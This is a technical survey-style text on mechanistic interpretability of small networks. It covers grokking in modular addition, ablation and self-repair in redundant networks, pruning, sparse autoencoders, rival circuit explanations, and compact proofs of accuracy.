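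Differences between runs with different random starting points can be as large as these effects. The four successful two-layer runs had delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, so a single run would be weak evidence about the effect of depth. Weight decay has a clearer effect. In the 12,000-parameter transformer that Ootani studied, the share of successful runs rose from 20% to 90% as weight decay increased, then fell to zero as it increased further.

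### The same features without the delay

A grokking curve rules out a plain lookup table, because the network eventually answers correctly on pairs it has not seen. The curve alone is not evidence of a readable algorithm or a sparse circuit, because any other solution that generalises late would produce the same curve.

A network can also learn waves without the delay, as Manning-Coe and colleagues showed with MLPs. They scored how concentrated each neuron's weights were on particular waves, with 1 for a single wave and ½ for an equal mixture of two, such as the sine and cosine of one frequency. The average was 0.43 in the networks that grokked and 0.53 in those that generalised steadily. The late jump in accuracy therefore adds little to the evidence for a readable algorithm in the standard model. That evidence comes from the model's weights, its activations and the two progress measures,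 which show the waves taking over the computation.

Grokking does not always produce a sparse circuit. It left 6 to 8 active neurons out of 1,000 in the parity networks, but a close copy of the standard transformer spread its outgoing weight over nearly all its neurons. Manning-Coe and colleagues also found that sparsity and readability can conflict. When they trained networks with stronger weight decay and small starting weights, they could delete 95% of a network's weights and lose only 5% of its accuracy, but concentration on single waves was nearly a factor of ten lower. They interpret this drop as a breakdown of the Fourier representation.

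## What ablation, pruning and sparse autoencoders find in redundant networks

Ablating parts one at a time cannot always distinguish a useless part from one whose function another part can take over, as a small invented example shows.

### Two heads that can each answer alone

Suppose a network adds numbers modulo 113 using two attention heads. Each head adds 3 to the correct answer's logit, and nothing else affects the logits, so the 112 wrong answers all stay at 0. With a margin of m, the loss is ln(1 + 112e⁻ᵐ):

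| Heads removed | Accuracy | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6 | 0.245 |
| Either one | 100% | 3 | 1.883 |
| Both | 0.9% | 0 | 4.727 |

With both heads gone, all the answers tie and the network can only guess.

Someone who removed one head at a time and measured accuracy would conclude that neither head matters. Removing either head raises the loss by 1.64, which shows that both contribute, but the loss doesn't show that the network can still answer correctly with one head removed. Only removing both heads shows that the network needs at least one of them.

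*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines the interaction between two parts as the effect of removing both minus the sum of their separate effects. In this example the interaction is 99 percentage points for accuracy (99 − 0 − 0), about 1.2 for the loss (4.48 − 1.64 − 1.64) and zero for the margin (6 − 3 − 3). The heads do not influence each other, but accuracy shows an interaction because an answer is either right or wrong, and the loss shows one because it does not change in proportion to the margin. The effect on the logits is therefore the better test of whether two parts affect each other, while accuracy shows whether the network can answer without them.

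Joint ablation quickly becomes impractical as the number of components grows. Four heads form only 15 groups, so a researcher could test them all, but 512 neurons form 130,816 pairs. Testing pairs may not be enough either, because if any one of three heads can produce the correct answer alone, removing two of them changes no answers.

The choice of metric also matters in the standard model. When Nanda and colleagues zeroed the direct path around the neurons, accuracy stayed the same but the loss rose nearly fourfold, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷. If a single wrong answer accounts for all the loss, this increase corresponds to losing only about 1.3 logits from a margin of 15. In the invented network, taking 1.3 logits from the one remaining head would raise the loss by about 1.2, nearly two million times as much. A ranking of parts by loss therefore depends on how confident the network was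 before the ablation as well as on what each part contributes.

### When later parts compensate

Each of the two invented heads behaves the same way whether or not the other is present, but in language models, removing one part can change what other parts do. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) found this in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, when it completed sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three "name mover" heads copy the right name, Mary, to the output. Removing all three reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 5%, because other heads took over. The study identified eight of these as backups and suggested that training with dropout had made the model more tolerant of damage.

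A language model can compensate for an ablated layer even if it was trained without dropout. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied such a model with 7 billion parameters. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt, then measured how much each layer contributed directly to the model's preferred answer. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more, and some late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred answer's logit, lowered it less. This compensation is usually partial. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) compares a head and its backup to an OR-gate, in which either input is enough, but cites McGrath and colleagues' figure that about 70% of the lost contribution is restored.

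Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads on ordinary text and measured

self-repair = change in the correct logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The amount varied greatly from one word to the next, and sometimes exceeded the head's direct contribution, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda found two causes. One is layer normalisation. Removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream, so the normalisation divides it by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the logits grow. This may account for 30% of the repair. The other is a small set of neurons that normally cancel part of the head's output and cancel less once the head is gone.

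Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the second cause explains most compensation. Suppose an early part adds 3 to the right answer's lead, and a later part, which they call a counterweight, always subtracts 40% of whatever the early part adds. The lead is then 1.8. Removing the early part lowers the lead by 1.8 rather than 3, which looks like 40% self-repair, although no part has switched on.

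Deleting the early part outright cannot show whether a later part is a counterweight or a backup, so they weakened the early part in steps. A backup should do nothing until the weakening reaches some threshold, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion. They tested neurons and other components in four language models that judged whether statements were true. Of the 81 components that the change could reach, 68 responded clearly, and 52 of those were counterweights. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three strengths predicted the responses at two others fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, all as counterweights. Rescaling by normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that they checked. This is good evidence that the response is gradual within the normal range of activations,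 although they acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well as a line.

The analysis also shows why zero ablation can mislead. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 10 on a true statement and 6 on the matching false one. Its neutral value is 8, and each statement moves it 2 away. Setting the neuron to zero moves it 8 below neutral, four times the normal signal for "false". The ablation removes the neuron's information about the statement but also pushes the model strongly towards "false".

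Gong and colleagues repeated the name mover experiment. Removing the three heads reduced a lead of 2.57 by 0.28, or 11%. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure how much a head's effect grows once the name movers are gone. On a scale where 0.5 means ranking backups no better than chance and 1 means ranking every backup above every other head, this method scored 0.94. The best method that uses only the intact model scored 0.67. Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to a useless part in the intact model. But their measure detects only parts that change their behaviour, so it misses parts that were doing the same work all along. It would be zero for the two invented heads, because each adds 3 with or without the other.

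When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the selected heads at their original outputs, the answer's lead fell sharply, so the change in those heads sustains the answer. That result fits either account, since a head that had been subtracting from that lead would keep doing so if held at its old output.

Some circuits have no backup that researchers can find. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had found for the concept of animacy in four language models and repeated the search on what was left. The second search found almost nothing that reproduced the behaviour. The paper notes that the search could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

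### What a one-layer model can repair

Most of these mechanisms need a later component whose output can change in response. The standard model has only one layer and no layer normalisation, so we can work out what it can compensate for.

The remaining neurons cannot compensate for a missing one. All 512 neurons take the same stream as input in parallel, so deleting one does not alter the others, and the logits are a weighted sum of their outputs. Deleting a neuron therefore changes each logit by exactly what that neuron added, and deleting a group changes it by the sum of the group's contributions. As in the two-head example, any redundancy among these neurons appears in the accuracy but not as an interaction in the logits.

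Attention heads are different, because the neurons come after them. Let x and y be the outputs of two heads, each equal to 1, and let two neurons compute

ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x + y − 1)

The second neuron subtracts 1 only when both heads are present. The result is therefore 2 − 1 = 1 with both heads present, 1 − 0 = 1 with one removed, and 0 with both removed, which makes this an exact OR gate in a single layer.

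So a one-layer transformer could compensate for a lost head. Nanda and colleagues removed all the standard model's heads together, so their experiments do not show whether that model compensates for losing one. A version with layer normalisation could also rescale its logits after a deletion. If the normalisation comes just before the unembedding, and the unembedding adds no constants, this rescaling multiplies every logit by the same factor, which can change the loss but not which answer ranks first.

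The MLPs in *Grokking Can Be Steered* have two hidden layers, so removing neurons from the first can change the second layer's activations. The importance of one neuron may therefore depend on which others have already been removed.

### How many neurons pruning leaves

Pruning removes parts of a network to find a small set that still works. Sager and colleagues used two methods to prune neurons from trained networks, without retraining the networks afterwards. *Magnitude pruning* removes the neurons with the smallest outgoing weights first. *Greedy pruning* tests every remaining neuron at each step and removes the one whose absence raises the training loss least.

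The networks add modulo 31. The table gives the number of neurons left just before test accuracy first fell below 95%, averaged over five random starting points. The effective counts are converted from the published participation ratios.

| Network | Neurons in the layer | Effective neurons | Left by greedy pruning | Left by magnitude pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, reference | 256 | 152 | 70 | 88 |
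| MLP, equalised | 256 | 254 | 155 | 215 |
| MLP, AdamW | 256 | 238 | 77 | 142 |
| MLP, reference | 2,048 | 344 | 73 | 143 |
| MLP, equalised | 2,048 | 2,046 | 171 | 1,692 |
| MLP, decaying gains | 2,048 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Transformer, reference | 4,096 | 2,494 | 140 | 258 |
| Transformer, equalised | 4,096 | 4,071 | 462 | 1,120 |

The network with decaying gains multiplies each neuron's input by a trainable factor that weight decay also shrinks. At a width of 2,048, all three training rules produced MLPs that add using waves, but greedy pruning left 18, 73 or 171 neurons. The size of a pruned circuit therefore depends on the training rule as well as the task. Under the reference rule, pruning left about 70 neurons whether the layer began with 256 or 2,048.

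The number of neurons left after pruning can depend more on the pruning method than on the training rule. In the wide equalised MLP, magnitude pruning left ten times as many neurons as greedy pruning, because it ranks neurons by their outgoing weights, which are nearly equal in this network. The AdamW network shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Its outgoing weights are spread over 238 effective neurons, but greedy pruning reduced it to 77, close to the reference network's 70.

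The number of neurons left after greedy pruning also depends on the random starting point and the accuracy at which pruning stops. For the wide reference MLP, it ranged from 33 to 98 across starting points. The equalised transformer, which had 100% accuracy before pruning, kept 395 neurons when pruning stopped at 90%, 462 at 95% and 1,208 at 99%. Greedy pruning considers only one removal at a time, so it can miss a smaller set of neurons that would reach the same accuracy without retraining. Its counts are therefore upper limits on the size of the smallest such set.

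Greedy pruning can remove 191 of the reference MLP's 256 neurons and still leave it answering 90% of test pairs correctly. It can remove only 160 from the equalised network, although that network better tolerates the loss of its most important neurons. Spreading the computation makes each neuron less critical but leaves fewer that the network can lose without losing accuracy.

A pruned circuit may also behave differently from the network it came from. Waves in a + b − c explained 90% of the variance in the wide equalised MLP's logits before greedy pruning and 81% afterwards. In both transformers, that figure fell from 99% to 44%. Sager and colleagues point out that 44% is within the range of their unpruned networks. But a drop this large means that the remaining neurons no longer produce the same clean waves, even though the right answer still usually has the highest logit. Gromov's analysis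 suggests a likely reason. Many neurons at one frequency cancel each other's unwanted waves, and pruning would remove neurons that mainly did this, because losing them hardly affects accuracy.

### What a sparse autoencoder can miss

Ablation and pruning take heads and neurons as the units to remove. A sparse autoencoder looks for other units. It is a second network that rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of learned directions, using only a few of them for any one input. If h lists the strengths of these features and x̂ is the reconstruction, training minimises

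‖x̂ − x‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in h)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features or strong ones.

Xu trained sparse autoencoders on the transformers described earlier that add marked values. Three to five of the several hundred features typically correlated strongly with the task, such as with the number or positions of the markers. Setting these features to zero barely changed accuracy. The largest drop came early in training, when the model was still inaccurate. Xu concludes that the features record side information, while the addition is spread over the network in a way that sparse features cannot isolate.

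There are at least two other explanations. The network may hold the same information in several places, as in the two-head example, so that zeroing one copy changes no answers. The loss of a copy would be easy to miss in a model with 100% accuracy, because the margin could fall a long way before any answer changed. Or the dictionary of features may be poor. If the autoencoder reconstructs the activations badly, the information the model needs may be in the part it failed to capture, and zeroing features does not remove that part.

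The choice of features also matters. The marker count is not the answer, and a model might track it without using it. But the count could be useful because an attention head averages the values it reads, and recovering their sum from the average requires the number of values.

Further tests could separate these readings. If the model failed when it ran on the reconstructed activations alone, the dictionary would be at fault. If it still worked, and removing larger groups of related features suddenly destroyed its accuracy, redundancy would be the better explanation. If accuracy declined gradually whichever features were removed, that would favour Xu's reading. Measuring the margin as well as the accuracy would make each test more sensitive. The experiment shows that the model can do without those few features, but it doesn't show why.

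Modular addition is particularly difficult for sparse autoencoders. Suppose the activation for a number x is the point (cos(wx), sin(wx)) on a circle, and each feature adds a direction of length 1 with a positive strength. Four features, pointing right, left, up and down, can reproduce every point. Their total strength is |cos(wx)| + |sin(wx)|, which averages about 1.27 around the circle. A separate feature for each number also reproduces every point, but with a total strength of exactly 1. The sparsity penalty on total strength is therefore lower for 113 features that each stand for one number than for the four that reveal the wave.

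In this idealised case, the autoencoder would replace a short trigonometric description with something like a lookup table. Removing one feature would affect only the inputs containing that feature's number, so average accuracy would hardly change even if the feature were essential for those inputs. A small average effect can therefore come from either a specialised feature or a redundant one.

### Training for sparsity

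Researchers can train a network to have a small circuit instead of searching for one in an ordinary network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code. After each training step they set most of the weights to zero, keeping only the largest in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, replacing each activation outside the circuit with its average.

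These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits with the same loss in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One circuit, which determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Removing the circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks, so the rest of the model did not contain an adequate backup. One model computes how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over the text. From this, the researchers correctly predicted that long lists would dilute the signal and cause mistakes.

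Sparse models are very inefficient to train, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Pruning an ordinary model after training takes less compute, but it did not simplify the circuits in a vision transformer. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from an image classifier, retrained it to recover accuracy, and then extracted a circuit for each of 100 image classes. The original model's circuits contained 15% of its 74,160 nodes on average. In the pruned models, circuits that reproduced their model's decisions equally well contained a share of the nodes that was 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points higher, or roughly 4% to 6% more nodes.

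The two studies count different things. Gao and colleagues count connections, and by a similar count Zhang's pruned circuits also shrank, to about a third or a ninth of their original number of weights. But pruning removed weights throughout the network, and the circuits' share of the surviving weights was at least as large as before. Part of the sixteenfold reduction that Gao and colleagues report could likewise come from having fewer connections per node. The training also differs: a network that is sparse from early on has to learn a method that works with few connections, while a pruned network starts with a method it learned without that limit.

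Zhang also shows that searching for a circuit can produce a false difference between models. Deleting nodes makes layer normalisation amplify the rest, much as in the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda measured. Without a limit on this amplification, circuits from the original and moderately pruned models lost more fidelity than those from the most heavily pruned models, which made pruned circuits look smaller.

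Sparsity imposed after training can also simplify circuits if the network has a chance to reorganise. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continued training existing language models with a penalty on every attention link between two tokens, while keeping the loss close to its original value. A model with 7 billion parameters ended up using 0.44% of its attention links, and its loss rose from 2.25 to 2.29. Circuits for particular tasks needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections. Draye and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the attention computation was redundant. The results show that a network with far fewer links can do nearly as well, but the original may still have relied on the links it later learned to do without.

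None of these three studies covers modular addition. The waves in the rotation algorithm need dense weights, so forcing weights to zero might lead a network to learn a different method, such as one closer to the three-neuron subtraction network. The sparse network's circuit could be easier to read without showing how an ordinary network adds.

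## Whether an explanation of a redundant network is unique and complete

Greedy pruning and magnitude pruning can leave different sets of neurons from the same network, each of which still computes most sums correctly. Either set provides an explanation of the network's answers, but perhaps not the only one. An explanation is *unique* if no other explanation passes the same tests equally well. It is *complete* if it accounts for all of the network's behaviour, including its margins and mistakes.

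The explanation of a network with duplicate parts may not be unique. In the invented network with two heads that each add 3 to the correct logit, either head alone is enough to get every answer right, and so are both together. The network therefore contains three perfect circuits if circuits are judged by accuracy. With ten such heads it would contain 1,023, one for every combination except the empty one. Only the circuit with all the heads matches the network's margin.

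The explanation may be incomplete because the five fitted waves leave 5% of the logit variance unexplained. This remainder does not help the standard model on average, but it could still have a large effect on a few pairs.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual interpretability tests identify a single explanation. They borrow the term *identifiability* from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. To count the competing explanations, they trained MLPs small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

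They searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they ran every possible circuit with all other parts removed and kept those that made no errors. They then tried to match each neuron's activations to the values of a logic gate, such as AND or OR. Starting from an algorithm, they looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. They tested each match by replacing a neuron's activation with its activation on another input and checking whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm.

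The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 valid readings each, or over 45,000 in all. The second found 159 perfect matches, even though the researchers tried only two algorithms, both of which fitted.

More neurons made the problem worse. Méloux and colleagues had considered that a larger network might leave most of its parts inactive and so have fewer explanations, but the median count rose steeply:

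| Neurons per hidden layer | Explanations, starting from circuits | Explanations, starting from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match to an algorithm. The circuit counts are lower limits, because the search skipped circuits that kept more than about 70% of the network. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, which fits the idea that spare capacity produces competing explanations. A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, which have only three neurons each.

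Some of these rival readings hardly differ. Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings of one circuit in another XOR network. Two of them have the same second-layer gates, P and Q, but the output is "not P" in one and "Q and not P" in the other. No input makes P and Q both false, so the two readings give the same output for every input. They would differ only if both gates were forced to false, when the output would be 1 under the first reading and 0 under the second.

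XOR also has only four inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so a gate has few cases to match. A wave fitted to a neuron in the standard model has to match 12,769 pairs with only a handful of adjustable numbers, so far fewer other formulas should fit as well. The problem of multiple circuits probably carries over better to the standard model, because when about 87 neurons share each frequency, many subsets of them may give the right answers.

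### When rival explanations do harm

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that uniqueness may not matter. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour or lets someone control it. Defenders of one interpretability method have answered the charge that it misrepresents a network's mechanism partly by pointing out that its explanations still predict and control behaviour. Classical mechanics also has rival formulations that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

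This reply is convincing for some uses. Knowing about one head is enough to predict the two-head network's answers. But someone who wanted to stop the network from adding would need an explanation that covers both heads, because disabling only one would leave the answers unchanged.

Choosing the smallest circuit does not guarantee a unique explanation, because two identical heads form equally small circuits. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron justifies dismissing a completely different explanation. They suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for every part of the network and give a causal justification for anything it leaves out. This standard would rule out both one-head explanations of the two-head network.

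### Scoring an explanation by proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turn this standard into a measurement by using an explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. The proof consists of a calculation on the network's weights and an argument that the calculation never overstates the accuracy, whatever the weights. They score the proof on how many operations the calculation takes and how close the bound is to the true accuracy.

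It is possible to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy without understanding the network. Running it on every input gives its exact accuracy but takes the most computation, while running it on none guarantees 0%. In *40*, an interview on the AXRP podcast, Gross explains to Filan (2025) that running an accurate network on half its inputs guarantees 50%. Without understanding, the guarantee therefore rises linearly with the computation, and a good explanation should give a higher guarantee for the same computation.

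Gross and colleagues tested the method on 151 one-layer transformers with a single attention head and no neurons. Each was trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks learned to give larger numbers much more attention and to copy whatever they attended to.

| Proof | Operations, roughly | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
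| Run only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers and bound some parts separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% |

The second proof works because attention takes a weighted average. If the network is right on all the simpler sequences that have the same largest and last numbers as an input and use only numbers from that input, it is also right on the input itself. This reduces the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The last proof takes slightly more operations than the third at this size. Simplifying the attention scores makes the number of operations in that step grow more slowly with the range of numbers, but the operations in other steps grow as fast as before, so the total does too.

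More accurate explanations gave better guarantees. In some proofs, the researchers approximated the table of attention scores with its single strongest pattern. The guarantee tended to be higher for networks whose table was closer to that pattern, even when the proofs were the same length.

Surplus neurons don't automatically lower the score. Gross tells Filan that the proof compresses the work of running the network on every input, not the list of its parameters. A wider network could have a shorter proof if each input used less of it. For addition mod 113, running the network on all 12,769 pairs takes little compute, so the reason to look for a proof is to test the explanation rather than to learn the accuracy.

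The method is better for judging completeness than uniqueness. Two explanations may lead to equally good proofs, or one proof may be shorter while the other gives a tighter bound, with no rule for choosing between them.

### Why unstructured leftovers weaken the guarantee

Ablating whatever an explanation leaves out shows how the network performs without it, but a proof has to allow for the worst effect it could have, which Gross and colleagues call *pessimal ablation*. The difference between the two results grows with the number of parts.

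Suppose each of 512 neurons has a small unexplained term that raises or lowers the margin by 0.05. If the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel and typically change the margin by about 0.05 × √512, or 1.1, which is small compared with the standard model's margin of 15. But if nothing is known about the signs, the proof must assume that all 512 terms lower the margin, by 25.6 in total, and it cannot guarantee any of the network's answers. Running the network on every pair would show that the terms cancel, but the proof is meant to avoid that work.

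Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the attention scores. The main pattern in these scores was about 600 times as strong as the next one, and Gross tells Filan he thinks keeping only this pattern makes the network perform better. But the scores come from multiplying several matrices. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Multiplying the matrices out would have solved the problem in this network, but it would be much harder in a network with neurons between the matrices.

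This affects redundant networks in particular, because spreading a computation over more neurons also spreads out the leftover noise. Gross describes projects that retrain networks to suppress this noise, but retraining can't remove all of it, since what is noise for one circuit may be useful to another.

One could also accept a weaker standard than proof. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work, sees problems with provable guarantees and instead proposes *heuristic explanations*, graded by a method it calls surprise accounting. Gross suggests proving what one can about the structured parts and using statistical arguments for the rest. A researcher could then rely on 512 random terms probably cancelling, but could no longer rule out the worst case.

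### Neurons as sample points of an integral

Yip and colleagues applied the proof standard to the neurons of a modular-addition transformer with fixed attention. On their account, the neurons at one frequency estimate an integral, each at its own phase φ. With w = 2πk/59, a neuron at frequency k receives a multiple of

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

The first factor on the right is the same for every neuron at that frequency. Its absolute value factors out of the ReLU and becomes the Pizza algorithm's weak-pair factor. A negative sign has the same effect as adding half a turn to φ. That doesn't change the neuron's outgoing weight to answer c, which follows cos(wc + 2φ), so the same integral covers both signs.

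Let θ = w(a + b)/2 + φ and d = w(a + b − c), so that wc + 2φ = 2θ − d. Adding up the contributions from all phases around the circle gives

∫ ReLU(cos θ) cos(2θ − d) dθ = cos d ∫ ReLU(cos θ) cos 2θ dθ + sin d ∫ ReLU(cos θ) sin 2θ dθ

The last integral is zero, because its values at θ and −θ cancel. In the one before it, the ReLU is zero outside the range from −π/2 to π/2. Within that range,

∫ cos θ cos 2θ dθ = ½ ∫ (cos θ + cos 3θ) dθ = ½(2 − ⅔) = ⅔

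The total is therefore ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), the wave that scores the right answer highest.

In a real network, the height of each neuron's rectangle is the value of the curve at the neuron's phase, and the width depends on the size of the neuron's weights. Yip and colleagues use the curve's slope to bound the error without running any inputs. They split ReLU(x) into |x|/2 and x/2 and apply this method to the |x|/2 part, which produces the wave. If |x|/2 is rescaled to |x|, the curve's slope is at most 2, so its height differs from the sampled value by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. Summing these limits over all the rectangles and adding an allowance for output phases that are not exactly 2φ gives a bound that holds for every a, b and c. The number of steps needed to compute the bound grows only with the number of neurons and the modulus.

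For the four key frequencies, the bounds were 48% to 70% of the integral's typical size. Replacing the integral with zero would give an error of 100%, so the bounds show some understanding. But they are 11 to 16 times the measured errors of 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel.

The same method shows what extra neurons contribute. For an idealised network with equal weights and evenly spaced phases, the errors at one frequency work out as follows, again as shares of the integral's typical size:

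| Neurons at the frequency | Largest actual error | Error bound from the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28% | 291% |
| 16 | 6.3% | 145% |
| 32 | 1.5% | 73% |
| 64 | 0.4% | 36% |
| 128 | 0.1% | 18% |

Each doubling of the number of neurons cuts the actual error to about a quarter and halves the bound. With 16 neurons, the wave is already accurate to within about 6%, but the bound is still above 100%, so it is useless as evidence. Neurons that hardly affect the answers can therefore make it easier to prove things about the network, provided they fit the pattern. They resemble the neurons in Gromov's construction that share a frequency and mainly cancel unwanted waves.

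The trained network has an average of 128 neurons per frequency and is less regular than the ideal one. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049, so the spacing is not much more even than random. By a rough estimate, the same number of neurons with random phases and equal weights would typically have an error of about a quarter. The measured error at frequency 12 is 5%, so the trained phases and weights must combine better than they would by chance. A neuron with near neighbours on the circle may still look replaceable, because deleting it only widens a small gap. Yip and colleagues did not vary the width of their networks, so the evidence that extra neurons reduce the error in practice is indirect.

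### What the integral leaves out

The other half of the ReLU, x/2, integrates to zero, so the idealised account discards it. In the trained network it does contribute to the logits, through the doubled frequencies that strengthen the Pizza algorithm's weak pairs. When Yip and colleagues fitted the two formulas with and without that half, the better one changed:

| Part of the ReLU included | Variance explained by the Pizza formula | Variance explained by the rotation formula |
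|---|---|---|
| Only \|x\|/2 | 99% | 85% |
| Both halves | 86% | 98% |

A part that the simplest explanation treats as zero thus decides which algorithm the output appears to follow.

The error bound from Yip and colleagues leaves out several terms, including the x/2 half, the constants added to the neurons and the path that bypasses them. It therefore limits the error of the integral approximation but does not guarantee the accuracy of the whole network, as they acknowledge in their list of unfinished work.

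The account also fits some networks better than others. In 100 of 151 networks trained from different random starting points, each neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency, leaving aside neurons dominated by a constant. Those 100 networks had 358 key frequencies in total. At 295 of these, the measured errors were below 0.1, compared with about 0.85 for the integral's typical size, and the median bound was 0.40. Many of the other 51 networks had only minor exceptions, with 27 having fewer than ten mismatched neurons out of 512.

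### Rival explanations of networks that compose permutations

Modular addition is a special case of composing the elements of a group. A group is a set with an associative operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set, along with an identity and inverses. For example, the permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects form a group. Composing two permutations means doing one after the other, and the order matters, unlike in addition.

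Chughtai and colleagues (2023) proposed that the rotation algorithm extends to all such groups. The network would replace each element g by a matrix ρ(g), chosen so that multiplying matrices corresponds to composing elements. Mathematicians call this a *representation*. To score a candidate c for the composition of a and b, the network would compute the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of

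ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)

The trace is largest when c is the right answer. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations of the plane and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), the familiar score. Stander and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained on permutations and gave a different explanation, in which the neurons sort the elements into cosets and the network combines this information to find the answer. This explanation resembles McCracken and colleagues' account of modular addition, but with exact cosets instead of approximate ones.

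Both descriptions can be true of the same neuron. Each of the six permutations of a triangle's corners rotates or reflects the triangle. A neuron that measures the top corner's final horizontal position is reading a number from a representation. The top corner can end up in only three places, each with a different horizontal position, so the neuron also sorts the six permutations into three cosets of two. Its activations alone can't show which description better explains the network.

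The theory of training gives a reason to start from representations, but it does not settle the matter either. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that, in a simplified setting with squaring neurons and the full table, each neuron ends up with one representation that cannot be split into smaller ones, together with its complex conjugate. Within that representation, the neuron keeps only a rank-one part of each coefficient matrix. The neuron in the triangle example has this form, but it also sorts elements into cosets.

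Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for a description that covered both earlier explanations and tested it with a compact proof. They reported useful guarantees for many of their networks, but said they could not get any from the two earlier explanations alone. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists their study as one application of compact proofs, which it recommends for judging the accuracy and simplicity of explanations obtained in other ways.

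This comparison is stronger than fitting each account to the activations, because a proof must cover whatever an account leaves out. It does not show that the earlier accounts were false, since either might describe real structure but leave too much unexplained for a short proof. Someone with a better proof technique might also prove more from it.
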